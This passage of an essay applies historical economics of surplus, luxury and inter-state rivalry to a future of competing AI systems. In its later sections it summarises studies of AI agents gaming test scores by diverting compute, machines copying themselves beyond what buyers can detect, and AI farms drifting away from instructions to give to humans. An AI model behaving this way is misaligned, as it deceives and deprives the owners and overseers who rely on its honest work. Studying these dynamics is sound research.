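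This partly answers the earlier worry that Clark's king would have too few subjects to defend himself. If he takes a tenth of output in this example, he has 324 subjects and 180 units of output to spend on soldiers, while a neighbour who collects no taxes has 400 subjects but no army.

The king is stronger only if he spends the surplus on soldiers. Levine and Modica compare a society that spends its surplus on swords with one that buys jewellery, and expect the first to win. They also think a monarchy that spends its profits on beautiful palaces "has less of a future". In the example, a population of 100 leaves a surplus of 500. If courtiers consume 200 of it, the state has 300 for its army, while a frugal neighbour with only 25 people could spend 375 on its own.

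But some apparent luxuries don't weaken a state. Levine and Modica note that jewellery that people can readily exchange for swords in wartime is part of a society's strength. Akbar's treasure was useful in this way. A king can also stop building a palace and spend next year's taxes on soldiers, although he can't get back what he has already spent on stone. And some luxuries may strengthen a group enough to offset the resources they use, as religion may have done in the American communes by helping members cooperate.

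### What better technology does to output per head

Suppose people in the example learn to produce twice as much, so output is 200 × √N. The strongest population is now 400, and output per head is again 10, but the surplus has grown from 500 to 2,000. With this kind of production, output per head at the strongest population is always twice subsistence, whatever the technology. Rivalry between states could therefore keep output per head constant for thousands of years, as Malthusian population growth could, but at a higher level.

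But this is a special case. Levine and Modica find that if population and output are related differently, better technology can first lower output per head and then raise it. They think this could explain why early farmers were worse off than foragers and industrial workers better off than either. In a later chapter in *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (edited by Bisin and Federico, 2021), they prove that if adding people to the same land can raise output only up to some limit, output per head eventually grows without bound as technology improves. Once the land is nearly full, extra people add almost nothing, so a ruler gains more from making each worker more productive.

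The theory allows output per head to fall, rise or stay the same, so changes in output per head hardly test it. The history of rich states with poorer neighbours is a better test.

### Rome

According to the estimates Wu prefers, average income in Roman Italy was about $1,400 a year in AD 150, a level the Netherlands reached only around 1700. Wu credits Rome's courts as well as its markets for this income.

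After the western empire fell, population fell too, and the survivors seem to have become poorer. By ordinary Malthusian reasoning, they should have become richer, as English labourers did after the Black Death. Copper pollution fell to a seventh of its Roman peak. Even the poorest Roman peasants had had tiled roofs, but now the elite struggled to afford them. Builders lost the recipe for a strong Roman cement and did not relearn it until the early thirteenth century. This is good evidence that the collapse destroyed luxury production much more than food production. Wu blames the invaders for most of the damage but grants that civil wars and epidemics had probably begun the decline.

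It's much harder to show that Rome fell because of its luxuries. Roman taxes took a much smaller share of output than the richest 1% did, so a government able to tax the rich more heavily could have afforded a far larger army. Yet Rome was dominant for nearly five centuries, from 149 BC to AD 329 according to Bisin and Federico's handbook. The eastern half of the empire kept its palaces and churches and lasted until 1453.

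### Song China and the steppe

Wu cites an estimate that average income under the Song dynasty (960–1279) was about $1,500 a year in the eleventh century, and says that Song furnaces produced as much iron as all of Europe did in 1700.

The Song's first great rival was Liao, a northern state founded by the nomadic Khitans. After 25 years of war, the Song agreed to pay Liao an annual tribute, and the two states stayed at peace for more than 120 years, during which the Khitans developed their own manufacturing. Then the Jurchens, whom Wu describes as less civilized than the Khitans, conquered Liao, and two years later they took the Song capital and the northern half of China. About a century later, the Mongols conquered the Jurchens and then the rest of Song China.

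Wu sees a pattern in which conquerors grow rich and then lose to someone poorer. The Khitans and the Jurchens fit it well. But the Song, who were rich from the start, outlived both. The Song also used part of their wealth to buy peace for more than a century, so luxury did not have to leave them defenceless.

The Mongols are an awkward case for Levine and Modica's theory, because China produced a far larger surplus than the steppe did. But herders already used horses and bows in their daily work, so they needed much less surplus to raise an army. Levine and Modica treat the Mongols as outsiders whose deserts protect them from counterattack, and they take the Mongols' strength as given. The geography is reasonable, but this leaves the theory unable to explain some of the most important conquests of rich societies by poor ones.

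Conquest does seem to have reduced luxury in China. According to Wu, the Mongols forbade workers and their children from changing jobs, and the first Ming emperor kept this system and discouraged the movement of people and goods. Trade and industry had provided two-thirds of the Song government's taxes, but agriculture provided 84% of the Ming government's. Tax figures partly reflect what a government chooses to tax, so they may exaggerate how much the economy changed.

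### The victory of Qin

Some states gave up luxuries deliberately. In the fourth century BC, the reformer Shang Yang punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment in the kingdom of Qin. Qin later defeated its six rivals and united China in 221 BC. This is Wu's best case, because the kingdoms competed for a long time and the one with the harshest rules won.

But Qin's empire did not last. The Han dynasty had replaced it by 202 BC and ruled for about four centuries. Levine and Modica's model allows for this kind of failure, because its most powerful societies can't sustain their way of life for long. Fanatics may conquer a great deal, but sooner or later they or their children want something else. Long-lasting states therefore have to leave people enough to keep them working and obedient. Some of this, like the salaries of Akbar's generals, can be slack for the people who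 receive it.

Weak states can also last a long time before they fall. The Qing dynasty put down one revolt after another between 1839 and 1910, and then lost power in less than a year. So a lavish state that survives beside frugal neighbours for seventy years may just have been lucky.

### Whether selection between groups is strong enough

Biologists used to dismiss group selection because selection within groups seemed much stronger than selection between them. If a custom helps the group but harms those who follow it, people who cheat do better than their neighbours, and the custom may disappear before the group benefits. Wu replies that the theory is about culture rather than genes, and that it doesn't require anyone to be altruistic. Families who took up farming, for example, did so for their own benefit. Levine and Modica rely on punishment to maintain customs. This works for rules that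 neighbours can easily enforce, such as a minimum age of marriage, but less well for hidden behaviour.

Groups can die out quickly. Among 14 Mae Enga groups in Papua New Guinea, five disappeared in fighting over 50 years, and new groups split off from the survivors. At that rate, half of all groups would disappear in about 80 years. But extinction removes luxury only if lavish groups die out more often than frugal ones. Even if 35% of lavish groups and 25% of frugal ones died out every 50 years, and surviving groups of both kinds were equally likely to found new ones, frugal groups would take about 1,600 years to go from 1% of all groups to half.

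Selection also need not eliminate the weaker group. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2022) models two groups of foragers competing for land. If a group that becomes 10% larger relative to its rival gains less than 10% more land relative to that rival, both groups survive, because the larger group has less land per person and so grows more slowly. If relative land rises in proportion to relative numbers, the group that is better at raising its numbers can drive the other to extinction.

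The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he was not sure an early version of Wu's paper was sound, but that it was probably the most interesting paper he had read that year. Wu calls the finished theory a "tautology" and considers this a strength. If luxury means whatever helps individuals at the expense of their group, competition between groups must work against it. That seems right, but it leaves open how strong the pressure was and whether a particular temple was a luxury.

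### What one number leaves out

Levine and Modica doubt that a single measure of strength could explain all of history. The sea protected England, which helped the weaker side in continental wars and so kept any one state from taking over Europe. The small Kingdom of Sardinia survived between France and Austria because both found it useful as a buffer. People in such places could keep customs that a stronger neighbour would otherwise have eliminated.

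The chapter in Bisin and Federico adds outsiders, fortifications and two kinds of government to the model. Military elites take a lot from merchants and other commercial elites in extractive societies, and less in inclusive ones. Where outsiders are strong enough to stop one state from conquering everyone, and attackers have good siege weapons, inclusive societies can outlast extractive ones despite usually having smaller armies. Their commercial elites gain nothing from conquest and lose a lot if they are conquered, so they have little reason to attack and good reason to defend themselves.

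Levine and Modica compare this model with 15 periods in the history of India, China and Europe, and it gives the right outcome for all but one, the Sui and Tang dynasties. They classify Song China as part of an inclusive balance of power. The model's record is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only three possible outcomes, and the strength of outsiders and fortifications is either "strong" or "weak". Someone who already knows what happened can easily lean towards the label that fits.

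### How rivals change the surplus

Rivalry between states probably makes the surplus larger and leaves people less of it to enjoy. In the worked example, a population left alone grows to 400 and has no surplus. A ruler who needs soldiers keeps it at 100 and collects a surplus of 500. If his neighbour does the same, neither ruler can spend much on music without falling behind the other, so there may be almost no slack even though the surplus is half of output.

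A state much larger than its rivals has more room for luxuries. If it holds two such territories and its neighbour holds one, it can spend nearly 500 on luxuries and still match the neighbour's army. Rome's elite had this kind of slack. A single state dominated its region about 37% of the time in China, India and Europe over the two thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, by the count in Bisin and Federico. Rulers therefore had long periods when they could have afforded luxuries without immediately losing their land.

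Levine and Modica argue that how long a state lasts depends on its strength when it is weakest, such as during a deep recession. If so, a ruler can spend freely in good years as long as he can cut back in bad ones. When the harvest fails, he can cancel a feast more easily than he can stop paying nobles who expect their salaries.

Migration is less likely than war to remove luxuries that only one culture values, such as its hymns. A kingdom that keeps a choir of a hundred men is still using food and labour that a neighbouring king could use to keep a hundred soldiers.

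## Whether the comparison carries over to competing AIs

Before 1800 land was scarce and workers could multiply, so most of them earned little more than subsistence. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains how AI could make workers easy to multiply again. In the Malthusian age, output came from land and labour. In the industrial age it came from capital and labour, and people built machines much faster than they had children. Labour became the bottleneck, and wages in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. Once machines can do every job that people do, Korinek writes output as

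Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour, and M is the labour of machines. The formula adds L and M together because a firm no longer cares which of them it hires. Factories can build more machines whenever a machine earns more than it costs, so M would grow the way the number of peasants once did, only faster.

Land, energy and raw materials would stay scarce. Chips are expensive for now, but factories can make more of them, and Korinek expects the price of computing power to keep falling. In the long run, the owners of land and energy would be the closest equivalent to Clark's landlords.

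Human wages would have less protection than they did in Malthus's time. When medieval wages fell below subsistence, the population shrank until wages recovered. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) finds that wages in an economy with human-level AI converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If an AI can do an accountant's job for $2 an hour, accountants will earn about $2 an hour, and if they starve, firms will run more AIs instead of raising wages. Epoch AI guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

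Unlike a labourer in 1450, who owned his spare days, an AI has spare computing time that belongs to someone else unless the law changes. So we have to consider separately how much slack there would be for people who own little, for the owners of AIs, and for the AIs themselves. The table lists the things that preserved surplus or slack in the past and what might replace them.

| What preserved it before 1800 | Nearest counterpart for AIs | What might be different |
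|---|---|---|
| Population took centuries to catch up with income | Chip factories and power plants take years to build | Copying software takes almost no time once there is hardware to run it |
| Landowners collected rents | Owners of chips, energy and land collect profits | AIs might end up owning the capital |
| Bodies needed rest | Hardware needs cooling and repairs | A repair gives the AI nothing to enjoy |
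| People inherited tastes for pleasure and status | AIs learn about human tastes from human writing | Developers can edit what AIs want |
| Seas and long distances separated rivals | Borders, trade secrets and perhaps outer space | Software and investment move quickly |

### How fast the number of AIs would catch up

In the earlier formula, the gap between income and subsistence halves in ln 2 / (ac) years, where a measures how much crowding lowers income and c measures how fast population grows when income is high. For AIs, upkeep cost replaces subsistence. Suppose c is 1, so that AIs earning twice their upkeep cost multiply at a rate that would double their number in a year. With a = 0.5, as in the farming example, the gap halves in 0.693 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years, instead of 139. Many English monasteries lasted 400 years, which is about 3 of the old half-lives and almost 290 of the new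 ones.

Fast technical progress could still keep income above upkeep cost. The gap settles at g / (ac), where g is the yearly growth of productivity. Progress of 0.1% a year, which held farmers' income 22% above subsistence in the earlier example, would hold AIs' income only 0.2% above upkeep. But if productivity grew by 30% a year, the gap would be 0.6, and income would stay 82% above upkeep. If progress then stopped, this margin would shrink to about 5% within five years.

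The value of a is much harder to guess. In the square-root example, a is 0.5 and landowners receive half of output, because with that kind of production a equals the share of income that goes to whatever people cannot make more of. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income. If a is 0.05, the gap takes about 14 years to halve, and progress of 5% a year is enough to hold income at 2.7 times upkeep.

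They expect the share may stay low for a long time but rise towards 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. AIs could therefore have a long period of plenty and then a rapid shift to scarcity, much like the farmers in *The Invisible Cliff* who settle an empty region.

A shortage of hardware could also slow the copying. Suppose factories can make only enough chips to double the number of AIs each year. With a = 0.5, each doubling lowers output per AI by 29%, so the gap keeps widening if productivity grows by more than 41% a year. But the AIs would probably keep little of this money. Each needs a chip to run on, and while chips are scarce, chip owners can raise the rent to nearly everything the AI earns beyond its other costs.

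### What owners would have to do to stay rich

Trammell and Patel argue that as rich people accumulated more capital in the past, each unit of it earned less and wages rose, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots remove this limit on the returns to saving because they can supply labour as well as tools. If labour is no longer a bottleneck and governments do not redistribute wealth, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all of it to end up with people who start out very rich, save the most, and invest for the highest long-run growth.

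Higher returns make this happen faster. Suppose most owners spend a tenth of their investment income, while a thrifty group with 1% of all wealth spends none. At a return of 5% a year, the typical return for buyers of Henry VIII's monastic land, the thrifty group needs about 960 years to own half of all wealth. At 20% it needs about 270 years, and at 100% about 90.

However, an owner who spends a tenth of a 20% return still gets 18% richer every year. Like a Roman senator with thriftier rivals, he loses his slack only if those rivals use their wealth to seize his property or to outbid him for land and energy he needs. While the economy is growing fast and the law protects his property, he can afford luxuries such as an orchestra.

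Owners also have to take the right amount of risk. Imagine an investment that each year either triples or becomes worthless, with equal chances. It gains 50% on average, but anyone who puts all their money into it every year will soon be broke. Someone who puts in a quarter of their wealth every year ends each year with either 1.5 or 0.75 times as much, and gains about 6% a year in the long run. This strategy follows the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investments to choose from, people who roughly follow the rule eventually own almost everything.

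Heirs used to break up family fortunes by spending them. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to prevent this with trusts, and note that AIs may be much easier than people to commit to a fixed policy. But if a trust never lets anyone spend its money, the money does its beneficiaries very little good, and they would have to keep putting off happiness, like Carlsmith's utilitarian.

A race to save could use up owners' slack even before AI takes over most work. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to do all the work one day, and expect their share of this AI labour to depend on their wealth at that time. Suppose two households each have 100. If only one saves an extra 20, it will get 120/220 of the AI labour, or about 55%. If both do, each still gets half, and both have given up 20 of consumption without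 increasing their share.

In the full model, households save around 80% of output. Without the race, they would save less than normal because they expect to be richer later, and for the first several years they would consume more than the economy produces. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race, because anyone who lends money gives up a chance to get ahead. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real households to react less. All households in the model are identical, so it can't show whether the rich would leave the others behind. But owners in the model have a reason to give up luxuries even if nobody threatens to take their property. The race ends once the AI labour has been shared out, and owners could then start spending again.

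### Whether people would still own the capital

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that people will go on owning the capital and that the law will protect it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks their conclusions depend mostly on these assumptions. If AIs may own property, the best savers and investors will be AIs, and they will end up with nearly all of it. If AIs may not own property, people keep their capital only for as long as the AIs, or whoever controls them, respect human property, much as English monks kept their land only until Henry VIII took it.

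Owners could also lose out without anyone breaking the law. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that produce both consumer goods and more machines, with each machine's software deciding how to split its output between the two. If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for machines that make too many copies of themselves, and firms would stop using them. But if buyers see only imperfect signs of what a machine does, one that makes slightly too many copies looks almost normal. For very small deviations, the drop in price is tiny even compared with the small advantage in reproduction, so the machines that copy themselves more spread.

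In the model, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce only machines, and people consume nothing even though they own all the firms and electricity. This is a serious problem for the idea that rents will protect owners, since a landlord's rent is worthless if nobody makes anything he wants. But the result describes only the end point, not how long it takes to get there, and the deviations that buyers are least likely to notice are also the slowest to spread. The model also leaves control to market prices, while a government could inspect machines and ban the ones that copy themselves too much.

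### Whether AIs would keep supporting people

Korinek thinks some demand for human workers may last because people want human priests, athletes and dancers. Much preindustrial luxury consisted of other people's time, so a rich owner could still spend slack on a singer's wages. People who own little and can't live on their wages would need support from governments, owners or the AIs.

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) tested how long AIs would keep giving to humans. In his simulation, 100 AI farms grow hops or barley and have to trade with each other to make beer. They send some of the beer to humans and invest the rest in winning more farms. Every farm starts with an instruction to give humans at least half. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms die. The farms that invested most are the most likely to fill the vacant places with new farms, which inherit their instructions.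 An AI model also revises every farm's instructions after each round. Near the end of the runs, the farms were giving humans only about 6%.

In this game, a farm that gives nothing invests twice as much as a farm that gives half. If farms that give nothing start as 1% of the total, competition alone would make them half of it in about 15 rounds. But how the AIs revise their principles probably matters too, because the AIs can keep only ten principles, and notes about which seeds grow well gradually replace the ones about giving.

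Giving lasted longer when farms refused to trade with partners who were not committed to it. Humans received 14% of all the beer when farms traded with everyone, 22% when farms refused stingy partners, and 27% when farms also refused partners who were not selective enough about whom they traded with. But this last group of farms turned down so many trades that they made much less beer, and humans got hardly any more beer as a result. Chassang found that pragmatic farms, which gave and enforced only when enough other farms did the same, did best.

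AIs might also help people because doing so benefits the AIs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from the fact that AIs of the same kind share software and data centres, so they can all fail at once. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematics problem. If people restore helpful AIs first after a failure, helping people acts as insurance. A family of AIs then grows fastest in the long run if some members help people and the rest put everything into copying themselves.

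Suppose people can tell perfectly which AIs have helped, and reward them only by restoring them. The share of AIs that should help is then

p/c − (1 − p) × h

where p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, c is the share of an AI's resources that helping uses up, and h is how well AIs can recover alone, compared with how well people can restore them. With p at 2% and c at 10%, a fifth of the AIs help if they can't recover without people. If h is 0.1, the share falls to about 10%. Once h is above 0.2, none of them help.

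This help would not be slack, because the AIs that give it get back at least as much as they put in. It resembles the grain that elites left to peasants who might otherwise revolt. Lo and Zhao also find that the help may not be enough for people to survive on, and that people may stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from helpful AIs whether or not they checked.

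### Rest and pleasure for the AIs themselves

An AI needs no sleep, and its owner can easily see when it is idle, but it might still use computing time for its own ends. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that care partly about their firm's profits and partly about a score their owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. The agents divert some of the firm's computing power to raising this score.

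Market prices limit how much effort the AIs divert from useful work. When AIs do less useful work, firms want fewer human workers to go with it, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, and since the AIs care about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. But diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely, which encourages further diversion. A disaster would destroy part of the firm's income without lowering the AI's score, so the more likely it is, the less reason the AI has to do useful work. For some parameter values, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

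Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because the models were guessing how badly AIs would behave.

The diverted time looks a bit like the time a servant spends in the tavern when he should be working. It is slack for the AI only if the AI can value what it does, and gaming a test may not be worth much to anyone. Pinter also keeps the agents' goals fixed. A real owner could delete an agent that wastes computing time and copy one that doesn't, as Caplan expects employers to do with ems. If masters could have copied their most diligent servant, few servants would have spent working hours in the tavern.

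### How quickly AI values could change

The most important objection to the comparison is that selection may have been too slow to remove the human taste for art. Human tastes changed little during 10,000 years of farming. A hungry village might give up its festival, but its children still liked music and could start the festival again after a few good harvests. If art survived for this reason, its survival is weak evidence about AIs whose tastes can change within a year.

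About 400 human generations lived in those 10,000 years. Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and releasing an AI as a generation, and estimate that it lasts between three months and a year, so 400 generations would take 100 to 400 years. With a 2% advantage per generation, a thrifty group of AIs would grow from 1% of the population to half in 58 to 232 years, compared with 5,800 years for a group of people. A developer who dislikes something about an AI's values can also try to change it in the next version without waiting for selection.

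*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this can be. In the experiment, groups of 20 AI agents did difficult arithmetic for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Agents earned money for every answer. When one went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. Nobody told the agents about the payments or the bankruptcies.

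In one market, agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they produced, but wrong answers cost them nothing. By the last round they wrote about half as much, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. Their instructions now included lines like "Silence is mandatory". In another market, where wrong answers cost money and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94%. When the experimenters replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, so the fall to 10% was not just a side effect of rewriting the instructions.

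A market where agents are paid for wrong answers is artificial, and real customers would often notice the errors. But the experiment supports Alexander's worry about anything customers don't pay for. It also shows that selection can remove something valuable by accident. Nobody charged the agents for being accurate, but they lost accuracy because they stopped using tokens to work out the answer.

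### Replies to the objection

Millidge replies that competition produced human tastes, so fast selection need not remove everything we value. This reply is weaker the less AI competition resembles the competition that shaped us. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents with no instructions about how to behave. When they competed to survive, between 9% and 14% of their actions were attacks, even under moderate pressure. When they all survived but competed for mates, there were no attacks. So competition can favour display and courtship over violence, as it often does among animals. But real AIs reproduce by copying, so they might never compete for mates.

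The study also compares the agents' training data to a genetic memory, because it gives them thousands of years of human experience to draw on. AIs that learn from human writing start out much closer to us than a random mind would. They may also stay fairly close, because leading models are so expensive that only a few developers can build them, and these developers mostly vary methods that already work. The most capable AIs are therefore likely to be recognizable descendants of today's, and weaker models with stranger values may never matter much. On this view, competition would act on only a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

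This is a good reply to the idea that every possible mind will get to compete. But Pilgrim and colleagues used just one model, and changing its instructions was enough to make it useless at arithmetic. Selection can still act on the many different agents that run on a few models.

Still, written instructions are more like a village's customs than like human nature. The silent agents ran on a model that could still work through a problem and would have done so again with different instructions. As long as developers don't retrain the underlying model, AIs could give something up under pressure and return to it later, as villagers did with their festivals. But developers compete too, and would have reason to retrain a model that kept wasting computing time.

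Researchers also disagree about how much natural selection there will be. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think AIs that can evolve might bring about one of the major transitions in the history of life. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Friederich, argues that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees, so we can't assume that it will make AIs selfish. If developers decide which AIs to copy, AIs will have the traits developers want, much as dogs have the traits breeders want. Such selection could preserve a lot of kindness towards people, but it gives no reason to expect AIs to have free time.

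Fast selection may also leave some waste behind. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 people who use AI assistants and imitate more successful users. Even after 2,000 generations, the population had not become uniform, because new variations kept appearing. A standard result from genetics gives a rough estimate of how much waste could remain. If 1% of copies pick up a wasteful taste by accident in each generation, and the taste makes them multiply 10% more slowly, about a tenth of the population (1% / 10%) will have it. If it makes them multiply 50% more slowly, only about 2% will.

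### Distance between rivals

The sea protected England from rivals, and Rome had weak neighbours, but AI developers and the countries they work in are much more exposed to one another. A stolen or published method can reach competitors anywhere in the world in seconds, and investors can quickly move their money to wherever it earns the most.

In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing capital where it is and puts all new investment into the other country. At a return of 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the country with lower taxes to have twice as much capital as the other. At 100%, it takes a year. Equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete faster than it used to, and they cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. A country that taxed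 AI to pay for its people's leisure might therefore lose its industry much sooner than a medieval kingdom would have lost a war because it had too many holy days.

International agreements could prevent this, and they might be easier to reach if only a few countries and companies matter. AI might also make compliance easier to check. Trammell and Patel are not very hopeful, because a country that refuses to join could attract so much capital that it outgrows the rest of the world combined, leaving the others unable to punish it.

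A country in that position would be safer from its rivals than Rome ever was. It could spend a great deal on its people, its art or the welfare of its AIs without losing its lead, if whoever controlled it wanted to.
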